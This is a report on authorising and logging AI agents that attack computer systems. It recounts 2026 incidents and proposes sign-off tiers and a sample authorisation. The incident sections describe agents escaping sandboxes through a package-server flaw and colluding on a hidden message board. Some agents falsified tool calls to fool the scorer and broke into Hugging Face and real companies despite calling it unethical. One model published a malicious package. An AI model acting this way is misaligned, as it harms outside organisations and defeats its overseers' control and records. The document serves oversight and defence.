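# Authorisation and record-keeping when AI systems act against external systems

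## Why actions against outside systems need permission and a record

AI developers run models that can break into computers, mostly to find out how well the models can do it. Authorisation and record-keeping are the normal ways to keep this work within limits. Someone with the right to give permission agrees beforehand what a model may access, and the people running the model record what it did access. Human security testers have worked this way for many years. These safeguards became a pressing issue for AI in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the Claude and GPT models, each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to any test.

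### The basic terms

The *developer* is the company that trains a model and decides how it runs. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to take many steps without a person directing each one. If a user asks which machines are on a network, a chatbot can only explain how to find out, while an agent with a command line runs the search, reads the result and picks its next command. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that a mistake in such a chain can spread and compound, because each step changes the environment for the next.

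An *external system* is a computer, account or service that belongs to someone other than the developer running the model. Examples include a stranger's web shop and a public code-hosting site on which an agent opens an account, but not a practice server inside the developer's own laboratory. A *high-risk autonomous action* is one that an agent takes without step-by-step human direction and that could harm an external system or its users. Logging in to the web shop with a password someone had left online would qualify, but reading a public web page rarely would.

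*Authorisation* is permission for an operation, given by someone entitled to give it. For a break-in test of a hospital's servers, that is the hospital, not the developer of the AI model. *Scope* is what the permission covers: the targets, the actions, the network boundaries and the period. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has a sample engagement letter for an autonomous tester. The agent may test every subdomain of one named website, using only the two kinds of web request that retrieve a page or its headers. It may make at most 10,000 requests, may not touch local files or start other programs, and must send its reports only to the operator's dashboard. The sample is a poor model to copy in one respect, because it has no end date. The paper calls the time window "operationally important", but its formal version of the contract has no separate term for it.

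A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to end. If the same model attempts the same puzzle fifty times, that makes fifty runs, and they will differ because a model's output varies. The *transcript* is the stored record of a run. It consists of the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. If an agent attacked the web shop, the transcript should show the command it typed, the shop's reply and any reasoning the model wrote along the way.

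Even a complete transcript may not show all the effects of an agent's actions. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, giving the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database may or may not contain a reservation. The difference can be serious in security work, where software that an agent publishes can run on strangers' machines that don't appear in the transcript.

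### Why developers have models attack anything

Developers have committed to measuring this ability. Every member firm of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one calls for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. To know whether a model has reached a threshold, somebody must run a *capability evaluation*, a test of what the model can do.

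The answers also go out of date quickly. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, first studied whether AI help made people better at offensive security tasks and found no statistically significant gain. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to agents running on Claude models available in April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. A developer who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what a customer could do with the newer models.

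The most common test is the *capture-the-flag* exercise. It comes from human contests such as PicoCTF, where, according to Anthropic, participants solve puzzle-based challenges. In the version for models, the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a secret piece of information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the challenge prescribes no particular method. Scoring is easy, because a model that returns the right flag has presumably broken into the machine.

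Evaluators also use *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One range at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) represents an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, and a model's score is the number of steps it completes. AISI gave some models up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for a single run, and the models kept making progress as the allowance grew. That gives evaluators a reason to let agents work for so long that nobody could follow the run line by line.

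For these tests, developers usually switch off the safeguards that protect a released product, especially the *classifiers*, which are programs that recognise and block dangerous activity. With the classifiers on, a low score might mean only that they worked, and classifiers can fail or a customer can find a way past them. OpenAI therefore estimates its models' maximum ability without the classifiers it uses in production. The model itself may keep its safety training, as the models in Anthropic's three incidents did.

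The model under evaluation has fewer restraints than the public version and has been told to attack something. Anthropic accepts that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Containment normally means a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from other systems. Making the test realistic makes containment harder. Test ranges commonly include lifelike details, so a real company's website may not look out of place to the model, and some evaluators have deliberately left the internet connected so that agents can download tools as a human attacker would.

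### How an agent reaches an external system

The owner of a system can authorise an AI agent to attack it as a test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test in which AI agents and human professionals attacked a large organisation's live network. The organisation's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The paper lists this as a limitation because real defenders would have fought back. Their involvement also strengthened the authorisation, because people responsible for the network were watching and could refuse an action.

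An agent can also reach an outside system because a test went beyond its intended boundary. The system's owner has not agreed to this, and usually nobody at the developer intended it. The technical barrier may fail, as it did when a misconfigured environment gave internet access to Anthropic's models, which had been told they had none. The boundary may also exist mainly as written instructions. In an AISI evaluation that OpenAI (2026) describes, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But the agents were deliberately given internet access, and nobody had told them what they could use it for. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs.

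The remaining route is *agentic misuse*, in which a customer, an employee or a thief uses an agent to attack someone else's systems. For example, a customer might point a coding agent at a competitor's payroll server. The agent may do exactly what its user asked, but the user had no right to ask it. The classifiers are normally on, because this is the released product, but the developer did not choose the target and may be unable to check a customer's claim to own it. AISI makes the same distinction between people who deliberately misuse public models and agents that exceed their authorised scope in research settings. The traffic may look the same to the server's owner in either case, but the distinction matters when choosing controls, since better network isolation in a test laboratory does not stop a dishonest customer.

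### What human testers already do

The nearest existing practice is *penetration testing*, in which an organisation lets specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The standard American guide to planning and conducting these tests is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for federal agencies but open to voluntary use by other organisations. According to the guide, a test often involves real attacks on real systems and may put them out of action, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but not remove.

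Before a test starts, the testers and the organisation agree on *rules of engagement*, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. The document identifies the target systems by network address and lists the systems that the testers must leave alone, which might include a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing. It also states which activities are allowed and which are forbidden, the hours of work, the addresses from which the testers will operate, whom to call, when to halt, and how to resume. It names every tester. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign it.

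Scarfone and colleagues also write that if part of an organisation's equipment sits on another company's network, that company must usually consent in writing too. The organisation's consent does not cover machines it does not control, and much the same applies when an AI agent moves between servers. Testers who want to depart from the rules need specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them or is in charge.

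During the test, the testers keep a log. Each entry records the date and time, tester's name, machine used, target, tool, command and any comments. Testers do not share administrator accounts, so that the organisation can monitor each of them. The organisation can use the log to tell its own testers from an intruder who attacks in the same week, and the testers can use it to defend themselves if someone blames them for a failure they did not cause.

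The guide is old, but newer guidance continues the practice. GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022), from the agency that manages much of the US government's property and purchasing, includes its own template for rules of engagement.

### Where an agent does not fit the rules

Before a penetration test, the testers and the system's owner agree on a list of addresses the testers may target. Evaluators can easily skip this step in a capability evaluation, because the target is often a fictional system they built themselves and there is no outside owner to consult. In the evaluations behind its three incidents, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The company now thinks that clearly stating what was in and out of scope would probably have kept the model off the internet.

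The NIST procedure also relies on a tester who knows the limits. Scarfone and colleagues say it is critical that every tester read and understand the rules, and a professional who strays into another company's database might notice. An agent relies on its instructions and what it infers from its surroundings, and either can be wrong. Even clear instructions may not keep it within scope. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built 30 tasks in which an agent could reach its goal only by violating the written scope, and ran each task with and without that scope. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on raw ability and 35.6 points higher on keeping to the scope. The comparison covers only two models, and another AI system judged some of the violations. Still, so large a gap between two models from one developer is reason not to assume that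 an agent will respect a scope just because it has received one. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that if the scope exists only as text in the prompt, an agent that follows a link off the target has already crossed a legal line by the time its operator reads about it in the report.

AI agents can also act too quickly for the reporting schedules used in human penetration tests. For a month-long test, Scarfone and colleagues suggest weekly meetings, with daily reports while the testers are attacking, and they expect testers to meet with the client's contact if they have a question about scope. That schedule suits human testers, whose tests mostly last one to two weeks, but not an agent that can finish a challenge within an hour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a single run scanned roughly 9,000 targets. A daily report could have informed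 its readers about that run, but it would probably have come too late to stop any of it.

Finally, the rules depend on a named person being responsible for each action. An agent cannot sign a document or be held accountable for breaching it, and its actions may be hard to distinguish from those of other agents. Before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, many workloads in OpenAI's research environment used the same credential for an internal software store, contrary to the NIST rule against shared accounts. A log that records only the credential cannot show which run acted. It is also unclear which person to name instead. One employee may have chosen the model and another written the instructions, while an *evaluation partner*, an outside organisation that builds or runs tests for the developer, set up the network. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*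 (2026) describes an "accountability gap" when an agent takes offensive actions without continuous human oversight.

Each control serves a different purpose, so one cannot replace another. Authorisation is meant to prevent harm by requiring someone to set the targets and limits before an agent starts. When prevention fails, records allow investigators to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April 2026, and the company found them in July by reviewing transcripts from 141,006 runs. *Attribution*, which means establishing the developer, model, run and person behind an action, gives an injured organisation someone to approach, and rules on responsibility determine what that party owes. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusions, so they did not know there was anything to seek redress for until the company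 told them.

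## What happened when models reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI capability evaluation left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account of the intrusion, as has a team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. In four other incidents, Anthropic's models got into outside systems through an internet connection left open by mistake. In a test at the UK's AISI, agents exceeded their limits using a connection the testers had deliberately given them.

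### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, the agent receives software with a known weakness and must produce a working attack that uses it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed only the intended weakness and warned that any other route would fail. OpenAI had approved attacks on the practice targets and let the agents install software from an internal package server called Artifactory, but it had not approved internet access or contact between agents.

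Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for other ways to pass. They discussed their tasks on a message board they had improvised, and 93% of those tasks were among the unsolved 198.

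Similar but smaller incidents had already occurred. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs left notes for one another on the package server. On 26 May, OpenAI agents that could reach the web through a filtered service found six publicly visible Hugging Face access tokens. They used these strangers' accounts to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's platform. This was more than six weeks before the main intrusion, although OpenAI has no evidence that the two are connected. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package server. The server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

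The next day, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. On 9 July one agent took control of the machine beneath its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to go online, but it got round them using a previously unknown flaw in the package server. On the same day agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login, and used it as a base for later steps. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform was not compromised, but the agents had full control inside the customer's part of the service. They also found a user's leaked credentials for another platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and stored files in that user's account.

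On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a production worker, one of the Hugging Face servers that process users' datasets, to reveal its credentials. That afternoon an agent ran its first command on a worker. Within another 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

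By the time Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They held keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They had also taken private datasets. They encrypted a 16 MB private archive and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset, and they downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Both contained material from CyberGym, another security benchmark. The agents also altered a private source repository and proposed a change to its code, but OpenAI reports that the change never reached a release.

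Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reconstruction that Hugging Face later published, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs. Not all of these actions took place inside Hugging Face. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that more than a quarter occurred on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained credentials from any production worker, and that activity peaked on 11 July with 7,677 actions.

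The accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, according to Fortune (2026). But the evidence for the scale of the intrusion doesn't depend on that cooperation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, already mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The security company HiddenLayer also examined over 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories (*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*). I see no serious reason to doubt that the agents broke in, or roughly how much they did.

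OpenAI is the only source for other points, including its statements that the incident did not affect its customers' data and that the only effect on Organization 1 was the use of one account.

### How the agents behaved

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with its cyber classifiers turned off. The Sol agents played a small part, but one ran code on a Hugging Face worker and another read ten protected rows of a dataset.

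The agents divided the work. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's work. Some agents acted against their own chances of passing. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group useful information.

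After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, others quickly joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they went ahead because they expected the results to help the whole group and were inclined to help their peers.

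The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks, and HiddenLayer infers the same. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and its account deserves more weight because it draws on the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could apparently have passed with the flags they already had.

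The same belief led agents to tamper with their records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain falsified tool calls, in which the transcript shows one command while a different one ran. The falsified calls METR found were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the manipulation of this kind it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. METR published its report before seeing OpenAI's, so it could not address the difference.

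METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did check the data for completeness by tracing 100 random messages back to their authors, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the reading, which is a more awkward limitation. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. The number of agents on the board is fairly secure, since a plain text search matched 1,196 transcripts, but the account of their motives is less reliable.

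OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training. In some training tasks, agents earned a reward after breaking into parts of their environment that were off limits, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This explanation is plausible, but METR's remit did not include training and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it.

The agents' activity continued after Hugging Face shut them out. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. That day, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems. The agents did not target an external system this time, but their activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion.

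### Anthropic's four incidents

In Anthropic's four cases, each agent worked alone. All four cases arose in capture-the-flag exercises built by one evaluation partner, Irregular, and they covered seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had approved attacks on fictional targets, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open.

The earliest incident dates from January 2026 and was the last to come to light. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried seven more times without success. It then came across an outside party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. The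 run ended when the model used up its token allowance. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, largely because the model had tried to stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused more damage. It was asked to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions against the intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. It made this mistake in four runs. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data in these runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that, in the most aggressive run, the model downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

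Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Anthropic tested how much that assumption mattered by replaying parts of the transcript with small changes. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the business was real and had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. For this model at least, clearly stating what it was not authorised to do would probably have prevented most of the harm.

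Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it had not set out to attack. While trying to break into a fictional company, it published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to open an account there, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, which would have limited the damage. Even so, one company's credentials leaked to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database.

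Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It has since withdrawn that judgement. When its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual steps, the copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the open connection remains a cause whatever the model believed.

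The remaining case involved an internal research model whose target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target online, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into nearby systems, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, concluded that the company was out of scope and stopped. This was the one encouraging detail in the July report, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It stopped much more reliably when it had a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, which it used in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

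The evidence for these four cases comes mainly from Anthropic. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the PyPI case, and it has agreed to let METR investigate all four. It also searched a much larger set of transcripts and found no other incident as serious. When it tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

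### The UK test with deliberate internet access

AISI's test had no barrier for an agent to break and no connection left open by mistake. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which came from about 8% of the runs. This is the number of times agents departed from the test's limits, not the number of organisations harmed.

Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 was also being tested there, and planned to assess those transcripts separately. Only a small share of runs was involved, which is some reassurance that most agents stayed within bounds. That share is hard to compare with the other cases, though, because Anthropic found its incidents by searching very large numbers of runs for problems, while OpenAI found its own after a monitoring alert. AISI could not have benefited from better isolation without giving up the realism it wanted, so its test depended more than the others on how the permission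 was worded.

### Approved operations and unapproved actions

| Test | Operation approved | Action not approved | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, May | Training tasks with filtered web access | Use of strangers' Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a traffic relay | Deliberate access |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym, July | Attacks on practice targets | Intrusion at Hugging Face; use of a Modal customer's application and an Organization 1 account | Escape |
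| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Attack on a fictional target | Administrator access to an outsider's machine | Open connection |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Attack on a fictional chat application | Theft and deletion of a real company's data | Open connection |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Attack on a fictional company | Malicious public package; entry to a security company's database | Open connection |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Attack on an assigned target | Break-ins at unrelated systems nearby | Open connection |
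| AISI, 122 runs | Attacks on listed simulated networks, with internet access | 19 actions outside the test's limits | Deliberate access |

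## Who signs off an operation, and what the sign-off says

Someone had approved each of the tests that went wrong in 2026. AISI describes its test as a "routine cyber evaluation". None of the approvals came from the people whose systems the agents attacked, and Anthropic's was based on a mistaken belief about the network. A *sign-off* is the recorded decision of a named person to let an operation go ahead. To be useful, it has to address both problems before the first run.

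### Two permissions from different people

An operation needs two permissions. The developer authorises the operation and decides which model will be used, which safeguards will be off and how long the agents may work. The target's owner consents to the attack. Without the owner's consent the test is a break-in, and nobody at the developer, however senior, can give that consent.

People can easily confuse the two because the target of a capability evaluation is usually fictional. The paperwork may therefore have no place to record whether an outside owner consented. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out what the company now expects of its partners, does not mention the owner's consent. This omission is reasonable for a sealed test but leaves a gap once a test has a live connection.

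An owner who carelessly leaves a system open has not consented to its use. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face tokens that were publicly visible, and they entered a Modal customer's application that had no login. An agent or a hurried employee might assume that an unlocked system is free to use, so the sign-off should name the person who consented and attach what that person wrote.

### From a sealed test to a live target

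The approvals an operation needs depend mainly on what the agent could reach. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their reforms, but neither says who signs off which kind of test. The four tiers below are one way to assign sign-off, based on the written rules that human testers use and the weaknesses that the 2026 incidents exposed.

| Tier | What the agent can reach | Who signs | When approval ends |
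|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Practice targets only | Head of the evaluation team, and a security engineer from outside the team who has checked the seal | When the evaluation ends |
| Test with supporting services | Practice targets, plus an internal package server or stored web pages | As above, and the developer's head of research security | When the evaluation ends or a service changes |
| Test with live internet | Practice targets, plus the public internet | A senior safety or security officer, after a joint review with any evaluation partner | After one batch of runs |
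| Live target | A system that belongs to someone else | The same officer, and the system's owner in writing | On the date the owner set, or when the owner withdraws |

The tier for supporting services exists because OpenAI's agents got out of their environment through the package server, although a busy manager could have called that environment sealed. A test belongs in this tier if its sandbox shares any service with other machines.

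At least one signatory at every tier should not need the result. A team waiting for a score before a product launch has a reason to interpret a doubtful network check leniently. Independent signatories will still miss some problems. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about its training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It does not say whether those reviewers had a stake in the outcome, and people can make that mistake without one. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which seems a better remedy than adding another signature.

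OpenAI already has two bodies that could review the upper tiers. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and advises the leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practice. OpenAI says both reviewed its response to the Hugging Face incident, but it does not say that either approves individual tests.

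An approval should cover one evaluation, however many runs that involves, because signing off each of several thousand runs separately would soon become a formality. The approval should also expire by the time the target shuts down. One of Anthropic's incidents began when a practice target shut down after 24 hours while the agent was still working.

A change to the network, further training or a larger token allowance should void an approval before it expires. Network changes matter because, as OpenAI warns, security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Further training matters because it can take place in new conditions. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July attack during a period when agents could already reach the internet and leave each other messages through the package server, so an approval for an earlier version would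 have provided little information about that model. The token allowance matters because OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board.

Anthropic has tried a version of this rule in training. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. It then required a new certificate for every repaired environment before it could go back into a training run.

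Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes an "authority ladder" for US government agencies in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. The lowest of its three levels covers systems that only read and advise, while a person remains responsible for acting. The middle level covers agents that take reversible actions inside tightly limited environments, with short-lived credentials and full logs. The top level covers agents that can, for instance, run code in production systems or communicate externally without review. Tsipursky wants an independent evaluation, strong isolation and tested incident response plans before an agency grants this authority.

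Tsipursky proposes the ladder in an opinion piece and offers no evidence that an agency has tried it. Its most useful part is the "authority statement", a list of an agent's credentials, network reach and other powers that officials must approve again whenever those powers grow. But the ladder ranks an agent by the authority it has been granted. By that measure, OpenAI's agents were on the middle level in July, confined to an isolated environment, but within days they were running code on Hugging Face's production servers. When a model can break into computers, whoever signs off the operation also has to consider which powers the agent could take without permission. The ladder also leaves out the consent of an outside system's owner, presumably because an agency would mostly use such agents on its own systems.

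### What developers now require

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them under a set of practices. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt these practices, and says it follows them internally.

By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's API, through which it exchanges text with the model. The API keys stay outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

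The partner then has the model under test analyse the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. Next, the testers tell the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Because they are deliberately asking for a break-out, they supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends long escape tests because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, and an agent has to get lucky in only one of them to escape.

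Partners must also confirm that the task is solvable in principle. According to Anthropic, an agent whose target is offline or whose task is impossible will often look for another way to finish, which makes it more likely to leave its scope. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must review it together to decide whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that went out of scope. Presumably a test that fails this review gets no connection, although Anthropic does not say so.

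These rules address the faults that Anthropic found, but they leave much of the checking to the partner, which is a weakness because a misunderstanding with a partner had left Anthropic's tests connected. The same partner may work for several developers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was also the outside tester in incidents involving OpenAI and Meta, although OpenAI describes the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion as internal. A developer would do better to repeat the network check itself than to rely on the partner's assurance.

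OpenAI has gone further in restricting internet access, which it decides by *workload*, meaning a job such as a training run or an evaluation. Technical controls now bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another machine. At most, they can use a service that supplies stored copies of web content. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service. Anthropic's joint review could approve a live connection for a dangerous cyber test, while OpenAI's rule appears to exclude one.

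OpenAI also clears each workload to restart separately. After it shut down ExploitGym on 20 July, it did not let even lower-risk cyber evaluations resume automatically. Each workload must first meet conditions for its environment, network, prompt, monitoring and review. This is more cautious than OpenAI's decision earlier that month, when cyber evaluations resumed two days after responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. OpenAI is also working out who may pause an operation and who may approve its restart, which suggests that those responsibilities were unclear in July.

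### Whether to disconnect by default

In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries called on organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to begin by *air gapping* them, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports. Air gapping means isolating a model from outside networks, including the internet. The experts made the request in an open letter, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI.

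The signatories base their case on how poorly anyone can predict what these models will do. For models that stay connected, they want developers to weigh each permission against that uncertainty, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. They expect later incidents to do far more damage, particularly to critical infrastructure. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn* quotes a passage in which they present the air gap as a measure for "the short term". In the longer term, they want an international body to set containment standards that would allow models more access.

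The case for live access is that a model tested without an attacker's usual tools may seem less dangerous than it would be in a customer's hands. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives this reason for the connection in its July test: "mirroring the tools an attacker would have". A developer that underestimates a model may release it with too few safeguards, and people using the released model could then cause harm.

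Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree, describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's point does little to weaken the case for an air gap, because disconnecting a sandbox also limits the damage from bad engineering.

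The two sides disagree about fewer tests than it might seem. In Anthropic's four incidents, nobody had wanted a connection, so the tests would have lost nothing without it. ExploitGym needed software packages but not the internet. Of the operations that went wrong, only AISI's test and some of OpenAI's training tasks would have lost something their designers wanted if they had been disconnected. Disconnection is therefore the better default, and a team that wants a connection should have to say which result it cannot get without one. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Before resuming them, it tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design.

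A strict air gap would also be difficult for evaluation partners. The model normally runs on the developer's computers, so a partner's sandbox needs some link to them, which Anthropic's rules allow. If that link crosses the public internet, the test is not fully air gapped, so the partner would need a private connection or would have to run the test inside the developer's network.

### A sample authorisation

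Suppose a developer called Tarn Labs wants to know whether its unreleased model, T-7, can break into a small company's network. Its evaluation partner, Quillgate, has built a fictional company for the test. A one-page authorisation could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | Capture-the-flag test, 200 runs, to measure whether T-7 can break into a small company's network |
| Tier | Sealed test |
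| Model | T-7, version of 2 November; cyber classifiers off |
| Targets and owner's consent | Six machines, listed by address. Quillgate owns them, and its head of infrastructure consented in writing on 4 November |
| Others who could be affected | Nobody while the seal holds. Quillgate searched for the fictional company's name and web address and found no real match |
| Network | Model's API only. On 9 November at 08:30, Samuel Achterberg tried to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox and failed. Log attached |
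| Shared services | None. Quillgate copied the necessary software into each sandbox beforehand |
| Credentials | A separate one for each run, valid for 12 hours |
| Escape test | T-7 tried for two days under supervision and did not get out. Report attached |
| Solvability | A Quillgate tester captured the flag on 5 November. The targets stay up for 24 hours from the start of each run, and the command for abandoning the task works |
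| Limits | 12 hours and 20 million tokens for each run |
| Earlier warnings | In October's test, an agent scanned neighbouring machines. Explanation and repair attached |
| Who can stop the test | The duty security engineer, without asking the evaluation team |
| Signed by | Petra Lind, head of cyber evaluations, who requested the test; Samuel Achterberg, infrastructure security, who does not report to her |
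| Expiry | 13 November at 18:00, or when the last run ends |
| Void if | Anyone changes the model, network, targets or limits, or an agent gets outside the sandbox |

Several entries record what somebody did and when. This matters most for the network, because "no internet access" would record only what Lind believed. Achterberg's failed attempt to connect is evidence that another person can check. The scope the agent will receive goes on an attached sheet because its wording needs separate care.

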